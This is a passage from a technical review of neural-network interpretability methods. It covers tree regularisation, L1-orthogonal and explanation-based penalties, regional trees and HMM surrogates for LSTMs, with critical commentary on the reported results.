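- They kept only examples from a moving window of recent epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), because old weights are a poor guide to the current network.
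- They retrained the estimator at regular intervals.

The estimator had one hidden layer of 25 units. With 100 units, it predicted the APL extremely well for a few iterations and then quickly got worse, a sign of overfitting.

Wu and colleagues expect the estimator to be much smaller than the target network, but it is smaller only in its number of units. It takes every weight of the target network as input, so for a GRU with 23,100 weights, 25 hidden units need 577,500 connections. Wu and colleagues fitted these connections to about 100 examples at a time. An estimator trained on so few examples can hardly learn how the APL depends on the weights in general. At best it can approximate the APL near the current weights, and in their plots it does so fairly closely.

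The 2021 paper acknowledges that the method lacks the kind of theoretical guarantees that L1 and L2 regularization have, because it depends on the estimator's predictions. It argues that if the weights change suddenly and the estimator is wrong, the network may take some bad steps, but the next retraining should correct the estimator. The design also scales badly, since the same estimator would need 25 billion connections for a target network with a billion weights.

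### Results on artificial data

The first test was a problem with two inputs, where points above the parabola y = 5(x − 0.5)² + 0.4 are positive. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 points, flipped 10% of the labels near the curve, and trained a network with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the problem needs. For APLs between 0 and 5, tree regularisation gave a higher AUC than L1 or L2 at any strength. Plots of the decision boundaries show that this was because strong L1 and L2 penalties oversimplified the parabola, while tree regularisation turned it into a few horizontal and vertical steps, which a tree can copy with few splits.

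The second test, called signal-and-noise, is the source of the three-node tree above. It has 100 sequences of 50 steps. One hidden Markov model with five states generates features 0 to 6, and a second, unrelated one generates features 7 to 13, which are pure noise. The label is positive when the first model is in its first state and feature 0 is on. The 2017 paper's appendix gives these results for test data:

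| Model | AUC | APL |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.918 | 17.3 |
| Standalone tree | 0.921 | 29.4 |
| GRU, 10 units, no tree penalty | 0.950 | 28.6 |
| GRU, 20 units, no tree penalty | 0.934 | 37.1 |
| GRU, 20 units, λ = 200 | 0.948 | 26.8 |
| GRU, 20 units, λ = 7,000 | 0.944 | 22.5 |
| GRU, 20 units, λ = 9,000 | 0.906 | 9.1 |
| GRU, 20 units, λ = 10,000 | 0.828 | 3.4 |

A moderate penalty made the 20-unit GRU both simpler and more accurate, probably because it reduced overfitting. But the average path length stayed above 20 until λ reached 9,000. At that point it was 9 decisions instead of 29, but the GRU's AUC was lower than that of logistic regression or the standalone tree. Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the standalone tree and found that it usually couldn't match the regularised GRU at short path lengths. With L1 or L2 regularisation, the GRU needed an average path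 length above 25 to reach an AUC of about 0.9.

This table makes the GRU look better than it should in two ways. Its AUC was measured on the network, but its APL was measured on a tree that mimics the network, and the tree and the network agreed on only 88% of test examples for this task. The APL of 17.3 for logistic regression also describes a mimicking tree, which is unnecessary because a person can read the model's 14 feature weights directly.

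The three-node tree's rule (features 0 and 3 on, feature 4 off) only roughly approximates the true rule, though Wu and colleagues describe the two as consistent. Feature 3 is on just half of the time in the first state, so the rule misses about half of the true positives. The second state can produce the same pattern, which leads to false alarms. Recognising the state more reliably requires earlier steps in the sequence, which the GRU can use but the tree can't.

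Every leaf of this tree is pure, so the GRU makes the same predictions as the tree on these 5,000 inputs. The penalty reduced the recurrent network to a rule about three features of the current time step. The network's positive predictions fell from 1,103 at λ = 1 to 587 at λ = 1,000. The tree describes the network accurately, but the network now makes little use of its memory.

The printed trees are hard to reconcile with the table, where the APL is 22.5 even at λ = 7,000. The networks differed in size (25 hidden units for the printed trees, 20 for the table), and other settings may have differed too.

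### Results on speech and images

TIMIT contains recordings of 630 American English speakers. The task was to detect "stop" sounds such as b, d and g at each time step from 26 acoustic features.

| Model | AUC | APL |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.775 | 23.5 |
| Standalone tree | 0.867 | 59.2 |
| GRU, 75 units, no tree penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| GRU, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| GRU, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
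| GRU, λ = 700 | 0.863 | 25.1 |
| GRU, λ = 800 | 0.747 | 22.7 |
| GRU, λ = 1,000 | 0.708 | 17.2 |

This is a better result than the one on artificial data. At λ = 500, the GRU beats the standalone tree, and its mimic tree has paths half as long. However, 28 decisions about acoustic coefficients are too many to follow, and shortening the paths further lowers the AUC considerably. Between λ = 700 and λ = 800, the AUC falls by 0.116 while the path gets shorter by fewer than three decisions.

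Wu and colleagues became stricter about what counts as readable. In 2017 they described trees with path lengths up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. By 2021 they thought that an average path length up to 10 may be manageable and that one beyond 20 would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to understand. They reported that they could reduce the average path length on TIMIT from about 60 to 30 before accuracy suffered too much, and called 30 "still not interpretable".

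The tree's inputs must also be interpretable. A tree that splits on single pixels is useless to a reader even if it is small. For two image datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), Wu and colleagues therefore trained the network on pixels but gave the tree the average brightness of boxes in a grid, from 2 × 2 up to much finer ones, so that it splits on regions of the picture.

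Without regularisation, the network was more than ten percentage points more accurate than a standalone tree on both datasets. With a strong penalty, its accuracy fell to about the tree's level. At low to middle path lengths, the regularised network was more accurate than the alternatives, especially on FashionMNIST. L1 and L2 regularisation had little effect until they were so strong that the network did no better than guessing. When Wu and colleagues marked the boxes the trees used, many covered curves, edges or informative blank areas. This is encouraging, but it is a visual impression from randomly chosen examples, and they expect such boxes won't be enough for richer photographs.

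The same papers report experiments on data from sepsis and HIV patients, and on a GRU combined with a hidden Markov model. For cases where one tree can't be both small and close to the network, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) proposes training the network so that a separate tree fits it in each region of the inputs.

### Stability and running time

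A reader would have little reason to trust a tree that changed every time the same network was retrained. Wu and colleagues trained ten networks on the signal-and-noise task from different random starting weights, with a strong penalty (λ is 7,000 in the paper's text but 1,000 in the figure caption). Seven of the networks produced the same three-node tree. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.01), the trees varied widely in size and shape.

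The paper describes the remaining three trees as close variants that share the same splits and features. This is true of two of them, which have the same three splits as the usual tree plus a small branch on features 8 and 9, which are noise. The tenth tree is quite different. It splits first on feature 13, also noise, and predicts a positive label for only 99 of the 5,000 inputs, compared with 587 for the usual tree. A strong penalty therefore made the tree much more stable, but about one run in ten still went badly wrong, even on a problem designed to be easy to check.

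The extra training time seemed modest. On TIMIT, using a GRU with 10 units on a single processor, one epoch took 3,977 seconds with tree regularisation and 2,116 seconds without it. Retraining the estimator only once every 25 epochs lowers the average to about 2,191 seconds. On the sepsis data the ratio was higher, at 2,015 seconds with regularisation and 822 without. The low average depends on infrequent retraining. In their discussion of limitations, however, Wu and colleagues appeal to retraining at every epoch to keep the estimator reliable, which would lose the reduction in training time.

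### L1-orthogonal regularisation

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) had more trouble with tree regularisation. In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, they tried it on eight datasets and got usable results on only three: the parabola and two small standard datasets. On the others, raising λ didn't reliably shorten the paths. They suspect the cause is the large number of free parameters in the two networks.

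Their alternative needs no tree and no estimator during training. It is a formula on the weights:

Ω(W) = λ₁ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖₁ + λₒ Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖₁

Wₗ is the matrix of weights into layer l, with one column for each unit, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, and I is the identity matrix. The first term pushes weights towards zero. If a first-layer unit keeps only one non-zero weight, it responds to a single feature, like a node in an ordinary tree. The second term pushes different units towards different features.

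Suppose two hidden units receive age and respiratory rate:

| Weights of unit 1 | Weights of unit 2 | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 2.83 | 0 |

The first pair is best for a tree because each unit tests one feature and both features are used. The L1 term alone doesn't favor it over the second pair, where both units test age, and the orthogonal term alone doesn't favor it over the third pair, where both units mix the features.

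The reasoning is weaker for later layers, because their inputs are hidden units and a sparse weight vector doesn't guarantee a boundary parallel to an input axis. L1-orthogonal regularisation also works poorly with few features. On the parabola dataset, 100 first-layer units share two inputs, so no more than two of their weight vectors can be mutually perpendicular. Only tree regularisation combined high accuracy with short paths on that dataset. The two methods performed about equally on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. On the remaining datasets, Schaaf and colleagues found that L1-orthogonal regularisation gave the best combination of AUC and path length.

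For each method, they took the smallest tree whose network was as accurate as an unregularised one, and measured fidelity over five random splits of the data:

| Dataset | L1-orthogonal | L1 alone | Tree regularisation | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Iris | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 90% | 87% | no usable result | 86% |
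| Titanic survival | 94% | 93% | no usable result | 89% |
| Hospital readmission | 92% | no result | no usable result | 81% |

On the other two datasets, all available scores were within one percentage point of each other. Regularisation clearly helped on the harder problems, by 11 points for hospital readmission. Adding the orthogonal term to L1 raised fidelity by at most three points, so its main benefit is shorter paths.

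It is also much faster. Training on the parabola took 43 seconds, compared with 2,842 for tree regularisation, and on the other two datasets the ratios were 30 and 73. These ratios are much larger than the factor of two on TIMIT, probably because a pass through TIMIT already takes half an hour, so training the estimator adds relatively little time. On a dataset of a few hundred examples, it accounts for nearly all of the time.

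The results on stability conflict with those for tree regularisation. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks with the same settings and counted the test cases on which all ten extracted trees agreed. On the Titanic data, the trees agreed on every case at an APL of 4.7 but on only 70% at an APL of 2.4. Stronger regularisation tended to make the trees less consistent, although the pattern was irregular across datasets. A very short tree depends heavily on its first split, so a different first split changes a large share of the predictions.

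They also question whether the shortest tree is the most useful. For a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, one tree had a single node, which tested whether the mushroom had no odour. The network it approximated reached an AUC of 0.88. They consider a tree with an APL of 6.1 more informative because it shows how several features combine.

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes both approaches as ways to prepare a network for tree extraction, and says that L1-orthogonal regularisation avoids the problem of a non-differentiable loss. But this regularisation only encourages boundaries that trees fit well. It doesn't measure the length of a tree's paths, which is unknown until someone extracts the tree.

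### A test on power grids

Engineers who run a power grid need to know within moments of a fault whether the grid will remain stable. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, trained GRUs on 2,000 simulated faults in a model of a regional Chinese grid, with 515 input features. Ordinary tree regularisation served as a baseline for their own method, and gave these results on test data:

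| λ | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97.0% | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 80.5% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 37.7% | 37.0% | 99.3% |

Tree regularisation worked here at λ = 1. The network's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, while the tree's rose by almost ten and fidelity rose by 13. But fidelity kept rising as the network got worse, and it was highest when the network did worse than a coin toss, so choosing λ by fidelity alone would select a useless model.

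An ordinary L2 penalty did surprisingly well. At a strength of 10, it produced a tree with 90.1% accuracy and 95.7% fidelity, slightly more accurate than the best tree from tree regularisation. The difference in tree accuracy is five or six cases in a test set of 500, and the L2 network was clearly less accurate, at 87.8%. The comparison also leaves out path length, so the L2 tree may have been larger. Still, the result casts doubt on the 2017 conclusion that L1 and L2 can't produce networks that are both accurate and easy for a tree to copy. An engineer who plans to use the tree itself would have little reason here to prefer the more complicated penalty.

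Wang and colleagues also tested the path-length estimator on a larger network, a GRU with 126,452 weights. An estimator with hidden layers of 1,000 and 25 units needed over 126 million connections to take these weights as input. Its average error was 1.122 decisions when trained only on weights from the training run, and 0.722 when they added noisy copies of those weights. They present the version without added examples as the earlier method, although Wu and colleagues had already used random weight vectors and restarts. Better training of the estimator raised fidelity by only about two percentage points at λ = 0.01.

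Their own method also gives the tree eight kinds of engineered terms from the physics of power flow, such as the sine of a generator's angle, and fits it to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-no labels. At λ = 1, the network scored 94.3%, the tree scored 92.6%, and fidelity was 97.1%. As in the polynomial experiment of Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub, the tree needs suitable features, but they helped less here. Removing all eight kinds at λ = 0.01 lowered fidelity by 1.6 points.

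Wang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Ren, Xu and Zhang, who applied tree regularisation to a standard test grid. The network was 95% accurate and the tree 90%, and the tree's fidelity to the network was about 87%.

### Penalties on local explanations

A training penalty can also target local explanations such as those of LIME, which fits a linear model around a single input. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, call their version ExpO (explanation-based optimisation). For each training input, it takes four steps:

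1. Sample a number of points close to the input.
2. Run the network on them.
3. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs by least squares.
4. Add the mean squared error of the linear model, times a constant γ, to the training loss.

Suppose the hospital's network gives risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at respiratory rates of 20, 22 and 24. A straight line fits these exactly, so the penalty is zero. If the risks are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the best line gives 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, and the penalty is 0.005 times γ. Least squares has an exact, differentiable formula that gradient descent can use directly, so ExpO doesn't need an estimator like the one for path length.

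The computation needed to fit the linear model grows with the cube of the number of features. A variant that changes one randomly chosen feature at a time needs less computation, but it improved the explanations less on average.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets, with 20 trials each. On house prices, the mean squared error of LIME's explanations fell from 0.140 to 0.057, while the network's prediction error hardly changed (0.14 and 0.15). On wine quality, the explanation error fell from 0.033 to 0.0025 and the prediction error from 0.65 to 0.64. Explanation quality improved by at least about 25%, and accuracy was generally the same or slightly better. On a dataset of hospital deaths, ExpO improved the explanation measures by at least half without affecting accuracy.

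In a user study, participants changed the features of a house, one at a time, to bring its predicted price into a target range, with an explanation of the model to guide each step. The 54 people included in the analysis needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO-trained network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose those for the ExpO network, 11 those for the ordinary network, and 15 had no preference. These results are stronger evidence of usefulness than a measure such as APL, although the task only required people to predict the effect of small changes.

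ExpO solves a different problem from tree regularisation, and the two penalties partly conflict. A small tree's output is flat until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, and a straight line fits a jump badly. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME has difficulty explaining small decision trees for this reason. A tree may also have to be very large to copy an ExpO-trained network everywhere, because it needs many steps to approximate a smooth slope. The choice between the penalties depends on whether the reader wants the rule for all patients or the effect of a small change for one of them.

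### Starting from a tree

*TreePIN²* (2026) combines trees and networks without a path-length penalty by fitting a tree first and building a network from it. Each split becomes a pair of smooth functions with the same feature and threshold, hidden units combine the conditions along each path, and the output layer starts with the predictions stored at the leaves. Ordinary training then adjusts all the weights. The network starts out close to a readable tree, but the construction alone doesn't prevent training from moving it away.

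*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) removes the separate network and trains a tree with hard splits directly by gradient descent. The tree is itself the model, so fidelity isn't an issue. Its latest version was more accurate than TAO, a rival tree-training method, on 80% of the regression benchmarks, by 3% on average. But each node of an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features, so these trees can be as hard to read as the soft trees of Frosst and Hinton, even when their paths are short.

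## Using a separate tree for each group of inputs

Tree regularisation can fail because one small tree has to cover every input. On the speech data, for example, the average path length (APL) stayed too high for the tree to be easy to follow. With a local method such as LIME, by contrast, the user can't tell which other inputs an explanation applies to.

Regional tree regularisation is a compromise between the two. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues introduced it in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019). The user divides the inputs into regions, and the penalty pushes the network towards predictions that a separate small tree can copy in each region. A hospital might want one tree for the general ward, one for the emergency department and one for intensive care. There is only one network, and exactly one tree applies to each patient.

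Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-dimensional problem in which the true boundary between the classes changes abruptly at x = 0.4. With one tree for all inputs, the network learned a boundary without this change. With regions as small as possible, neighbouring points got very different rules. With two regions that met at x = 0.4, the network learned a simple boundary in each.

### Three ways to combine the regions

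Let Ωᵣ(W) be the APL of the tree that mimics the network in region r, where W is the network's weights and there are R regions. The simplest penalty adds up the regions:

Ω_sum(W) = Ω₁(W) + Ω₂(W) + … + Ω_R(W)

The sum falls by the same amount whichever region's tree loses a decision. Suppose the general ward needs a tree with one decision and intensive care needs an APL of 8. The network can lower the penalty by 1 if it predicts low risk for everybody on the general ward. If few patients there die, this raises the prediction loss only slightly, and it may be much easier than shortening the intensive-care tree. But the network is then useless for the general ward. Wu and colleagues tested the sum on a problem with one simple and one complicated region. They trained a network from two different starting points, and both times it ended up making a trivial prediction for a whole region.

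They describe the sum as equivalent to ordinary tree regularisation with a tree that first branches by region. Strictly, this is true only when the regions contain the same number of inputs, because the APL of a single tree is an average over inputs. In the plain sum, a region with 50 patients counts as much as one with 5,000, so simplifying the model in a small region can reduce the penalty just as much while affecting far fewer predictions.

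The second penalty is the maximum:

Ω_max(W) = max(Ω₁(W), Ω₂(W), …, Ω_R(W))

(The 2021 paper calls this an L0 norm, but the usual name is the L∞ norm.) Flattening the general ward no longer lowers the penalty, because only the region with the longest paths affects it. However, each training step works on one region and ignores what happens to the others. Training was slow, and it tended to shorten the paths in one region while lengthening them in another, and then to do the reverse.

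The third penalty uses sparsemax, a function that Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced for other purposes. It turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. The more common softmax function does this too, but it gives every score a weight above zero, whereas sparsemax can give a weight of exactly zero. Here the scores are the estimated path lengths Ω̂₁ to Ω̂_R, and sparsemax picks the weights closest to them:

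minimise Σᵣ (pᵣ − Ω̂ᵣ)², with every pᵣ ≥ 0 and Σᵣ pᵣ = 1

The penalty is then the weighted sum Σᵣ pᵣ Ω̂ᵣ. The solution is found by subtracting the same threshold τ from every score and replacing any negative result with zero. Suppose the estimated path lengths are 6.0 for intensive care, 5.6 for the emergency department and 2.0 for the general ward.

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the kth score) is greater than the sum of the top k scores. For k = 2, this compares 12.2 with 11.6, so the condition holds. For k = 3, it compares 7 with 13.6, so it fails. Two regions therefore share the weight.
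3. Compute τ = (6.0 + 5.6 − 1) / 2 = 5.3.
4. Subtract τ from each score, which leaves 0.7, 0.3 and (after replacing −3.3) 0.

| Region | Estimated APL | Sparsemax weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 6.0 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Emergency department | 5.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| General ward | 2.0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The penalty is 0.7 × 6.0 + 0.3 × 5.6 = 5.88. If training shortens the intensive-care paths to 5.4, the weights change to 0.4 for intensive care and 0.6 for the emergency department. The maximum would have moved all the weight from intensive care to the emergency department.

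Sparsemax has this advantage only when the highest APLs are close together. Any region whose APL is at least one decision below the highest gets no weight. If intensive care had an APL of 7.0 in this example, it would get all the weight, and the penalty would equal the maximum. The one-decision cutoff depends on the units, so dividing all path lengths by 10 before applying sparsemax would spread the weight over more regions. Still, Wu and colleagues found sparsemax faster and more stable than the maximum. They also tried softmax and other penalties that include every region, but all of them reduced some simple regions to trivial predictions.

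### Keeping the estimators accurate

Each region needs its own path-length estimator, and at first these estimators were often wrong. A small change to the weights can considerably alter the predictions in one region while hardly affecting the network as a whole. Repeated runs also gave different results. Wu and colleagues made three changes to address these problems.

The first was a better supply of examples for the estimators. In the earlier work they had used random weight vectors and restarts, but for regions these added more noise than information. They now mix recent weight vectors W₁ to W_J from the same training run:

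W_new = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + a_JW_J

The algorithm mixes weights that the network has recently had, using random coefficients from a Dirichlet distribution, which are non-negative and add up to 1. For every mixture, it fits the regional trees and records their true path lengths. Because the mixtures lie between recent weights, they are more relevant than random vectors, but an estimator can't learn much from them about directions in which training has not yet moved.

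The second change made tree fitting deterministic. Common implementations of CART make some random choices, such as which features to consider at a split, so the same network can produce trees with different path lengths. Fixing the random seed removes this variation, which no estimator can predict from the network's weights.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of these two changes over 500 epochs:

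| Setting | Mean squared error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixtures | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With mixtures | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Random tree fitting | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Deterministic tree fitting | 0.024 | 0.371 |

A mean squared error of 0.015 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12 decisions, and 0.116 to about 0.34. Both are small compared with path lengths of 5 or 10. The highest errors fell by about 70% and 79%. These matter more than the typical errors because a single bad estimate can push the network in the wrong direction.

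The third change was pruning, which removes branches that lengthen a tree's paths without changing its output. Networks with the same behavior are then more likely to get the same APL.

On a hospital dataset, training with five regional trees took less than twice as long as training with one. An epoch took 2.4 seconds with an L2 penalty, 5.9 with one tree and 6.6 with five. Each round of generating 1,000 mixtures, computing their path lengths and retraining took 21 seconds for one estimator and 40 for five. Wu and colleagues also tried methods that don't use estimators, such as the Nelder–Mead search algorithm, but these were too slow or got stuck in poor solutions that depended on the starting point.

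### Results on test problems

On the two-dimensional problem, the regional network with the sparsemax penalty reached an accuracy of 0.931 at an APL of 8.2, while the network with a single tree reached 0.845 at an APL of 6.3. Because the regional network's paths were also about two decisions longer on average, this comparison alone doesn't show how much of its higher accuracy came from using regions and how much came from allowing more complexity.

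The experiments on four public datasets from the UCI repository are more useful here because they cover a range of path lengths. Wu and colleagues trained a six-layer network three times at each of 20 regularisation strengths. They divided each dataset into five regions with k-means, which groups similar inputs around k centres. To make the path lengths comparable, they fitted five regional trees to every network after training, including networks trained with other penalties. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

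| Dataset | Examples | APL range where regional penalty was best | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 3–6 | 89.2% |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 19,020 | 4–7 | 88.1% |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 5–8 | 91.0% |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 3–4 | 87.6% |

A person can follow paths this short by hand. With L2 or single-tree regularisation, many networks soon began predicting the same class for everybody as the penalty increased. The regional penalty traded accuracy for simplicity more gradually. When it was strong, the networks performed about as well as separate trees trained directly on the data in each region, so using a neural network no longer improved performance.

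The 2019 paper reports that giving a single tree the region number as an extra feature did not provide this benefit.

There are reasons to be cautious about the F1 scores. Wu and colleagues trained without early stopping (ending training when performance on held-out data stops improving) so that overfitting would show, which makes the unregularised network a weak baseline. On the bank data, the best scores were only about 0.2. About 12% of the people in that dataset subscribed to the product on offer, so a model that predicted a subscription for everybody would score about 0.21.

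The fidelity scores mean that the tree and the network disagree on roughly one input in ten. The scores are also averages over all regions, so they can hide poor fidelity in a single region, which regional trees should prevent. If four equally large regions have a fidelity of 95% and the fifth has 60%, the average is still 88%. Wu and colleagues suggest running both models on each new input and taking more care when they disagree. This is easy to do, and it would also reveal a region where the tree often disagrees with the network.

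### Choosing the regions

Regional tree regularisation requires the regions to be defined in advance. Wu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an expert can choose groups that already matter in practice, such as hospital units or levels of severity. The expert can also revise the regions, and one intensive-care physician suggested new ones after reading the trees.

A poor choice of regions can undo much of the benefit. If the user in the two-dimensional problem put the border at x = 0.6 instead of 0.4, the left region would contain parts of both rules. Its tree would need an extra question to separate them, which could easily give that region the longest paths. The penalty would then concentrate on a region that is complicated only because the border is misplaced. Wu and colleagues tried one partition for each UCI dataset, so those results don't show how sensitive the method is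 to such errors.

The penalty can fail to reflect complex behavior in small regions. The minimum leaf size was 25 for the wine data and 100 for the other three datasets. With a minimum of 100, a region with fewer than 200 examples can't be split, so its tree has no decisions and an APL of zero, however complex the network's behavior is there.

The regions also have to be understandable. Anyone can check whether a patient is in intensive care, but with k-means regions the reader must first work out which of five centres is nearest. The APL doesn't count this step. On the wine data, which has 11 features, the step requires computing 55 squared differences, far more work than following a tree with four decisions.

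In the extreme case, one region could contain all the patients the network classifies as high-risk, and a second region everybody else. Both trees would then have an APL of zero and a fidelity of 100%, but they would explain nothing, because the choice of region would already determine the prediction. Any method that learns regions automatically has to avoid a milder version of this problem.

### Learning the regions

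Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, let the algorithm decide which inputs a simple model should cover. They start with a trained image classifier and a set of concepts that a person can recognise in the images. Each round has three steps:

1. A selector network reads the concepts in each image and decides whether a new rule-based model should handle it. The rule-based model must cover at least a set share of the images.
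2. The rule-based model learns to reproduce the classifier's outputs on the images it receives.
3. A new network learns the difference between the classifier and the rules, so that it can handle the remaining images. It takes the classifier's place in the next round.

The process stops when the rules cover at least 90% of the images or when the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70%. On datasets of birds, other animals, skin lesions and chest X-rays, this produced three to six rule-based models. The remaining networks got worse from round to round, which suggests the images left over were harder.

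This approach has the advantage of not forcing a simple explanation on every input. However, the selector is a neural network, so a person can read the rules for an image but can't see why those rules apply to it.

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) try to make both parts readable. A ReLU network reduces to one weighted sum for each combination of on and off units, but a deep network has far too many combinations, so they first distil it into a student network with a single wide hidden layer. They record which of the student's hidden units are on for each input, cluster these patterns into K regions, and fit a linear model in each region. They then train a logistic regression, called the gate, to predict the region from the input features. The gate's weights show why an input belongs to a region, and the linear model's weights show how the prediction is calculated.

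Because the regions come from the student's hidden units, the step that assigns inputs to regions is less able to make the prediction itself. On artificial data with five known regions, REALM's regions were closer to the true ones than those of two earlier methods, MLM and SEE-Net, which cluster the values of hidden units instead of their on-off patterns. On three tabular datasets, REALM was more accurate than the interpretable versions of both methods but less accurate than ordinary neural networks.

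The gate predicted the regions almost perfectly on four of six datasets. It did worse on California house prices, where REALM used 150 regions. Cheng and colleagues explain the disadvantages of so many regions with an idealised model in which a linear gate with known regions receives slightly noisy inputs. To guarantee that noise won't move an input to another region, they need a margin proportional to √(2 ln(K − 1)), where K is the number of regions. Going from 5 regions to 150 raises this factor from 1.67 to 3.16, so the margin has to be nearly twice as large. Each region also has a thirtieth as much data, and a feature's effect has to be about 5.5 times as large to guarantee that the linear model will detect it.

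REALM fits its linear models mainly to the true labels, and Cheng and colleagues evaluate them mostly by predictive performance. The results are therefore better evidence of whether the regions help prediction than of how closely the linear models copy the original network. Even if each linear model is readable, 150 are too many for most people to compare.

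## Pairing recurrent networks with hidden Markov models

A decision tree that takes only one time step as input can't represent a network's memory, as in the signal-and-noise experiment. A hidden Markov model (HMM) has memory because its current state depends on the previous one.

Researchers have combined HMMs with recurrent networks in three ways. They have fitted an HMM to the hidden states of a trained network, trained an HMM first and put a small network beside it, and used a tree-regularised network to correct an HMM's mistakes. Only the first approach produces a surrogate model, because in the other two the HMM is part of the model that makes the predictions.

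A network's hidden state, a list of numbers, is different from the state of an HMM.

### Fitting an HMM to a trained LSTM

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, worked with LSTMs that read text one character at a time and predict the next character. They recorded the hidden state of a trained two-layer LSTM after each character and fitted an HMM with 20 states to these vectors. Each HMM state has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and covariance, so it describes one cloud of LSTM vectors. The fitting takes five steps:

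1. Sort the vectors into 20 clusters with k-means and use the clusters as a first guess at the HMM's states.
2. Draw a new HMM state for every character, given the current transition probabilities and Gaussians. A forward pass through the text computes how probable each state is, and a backward pass draws the states.
3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and draw new transition probabilities from the distribution that these counts imply.
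4. Draw a new mean and covariance for each state, based on the vectors now assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

This is Gibbs sampling, which draws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez chose 20 states because the first 20 principal components captured almost all the variance of the LSTM's vectors. This is a weak reason, because the number of dimensions is a poor guide to the number of clusters. For example, points can form ten clusters along a single line or spread over 20 dimensions without forming any.

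They scored each HMM by the probability it gave to the next character y:

P(y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ Eⱼ(y)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the HMM is now in state i, Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and Eⱼ(y) is the probability that state j produces y. Suppose there are two states, "inside a word" and "end of a word", with current probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The HMM stays in "inside" with probability 0.9 and in "end" with probability 0.8. The next state is then "inside" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and "end" with probability 0.31. If "inside" produces a space with probability 0.05 and "end" with probability 0.6, the probability that the next symbol is a space is 0.69 × 0.05 + 0.31 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

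The reported score is the average logarithm of this probability, so values closer to zero are better. A character with a probability of 0.22 contributes −1.51. These are the validation scores on a Shakespeare text of one million characters and on the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, with five million:

| Model | Shakespeare | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| HMM fitted to LSTM states, 20 states | −2.74 | −2.58 |
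| HMM trained on the text, 10 states | −2.69 | −2.43 |
| HMM trained on the text, 20 states | −2.50 | −2.28 |

The HMM fitted to the LSTM did worse than an HMM trained on the text with half as many states. On Shakespeare, it gave the correct character a typical probability of 6.5%, compared with 8.2% for the 20-state HMM trained on the text. This is the opposite of the TREPAN result, where a tree learned more from a network than from the original labels. A likely reason is that the Gaussians describe whatever varies most in the LSTM's vectors, which may not help predict the next character.

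The comparison has two gaps. First, a Gaussian HMM produces vectors rather than characters, so applying the formula requires an extra table of character probabilities. The parameter count listed for Shakespeare, 1,300, equals 20 states times 65 characters, which suggests that such a table existed, but Krakovna and Doshi-Velez don't explain how they estimated it. Second, they measured how well the HMM predicts the text, not how often it agrees with the LSTM, so its fidelity to the LSTM is unknown. They left this design out of a later version of the paper.

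### Putting a small LSTM beside an HMM

Their other design starts with an HMM trained on the text. At each character, the HMM's forward pass gives a probability for every state. An LSTM's output layer uses these probabilities and the LSTM's own hidden state to predict the next character. The LSTM only has to learn what the HMM does not capture, so it can be smaller, and Krakovna and Doshi-Velez hoped a person could interpret its few dimensions one by one.

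In the sequential version, the HMM is finished before the LSTM's training starts. In the joint version, gradient descent trains both at once, which took about ten times as long. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez give these scores for Shakespeare and for the source code of the Linux kernel (five million characters):

| Text | LSTM dimensions | LSTM alone | Sequential, 10 HMM states | Sequential, 20 HMM states | Joint, 10 HMM states |
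|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 5 | −2.41 | −2.30 | −2.26 | −2.21 |
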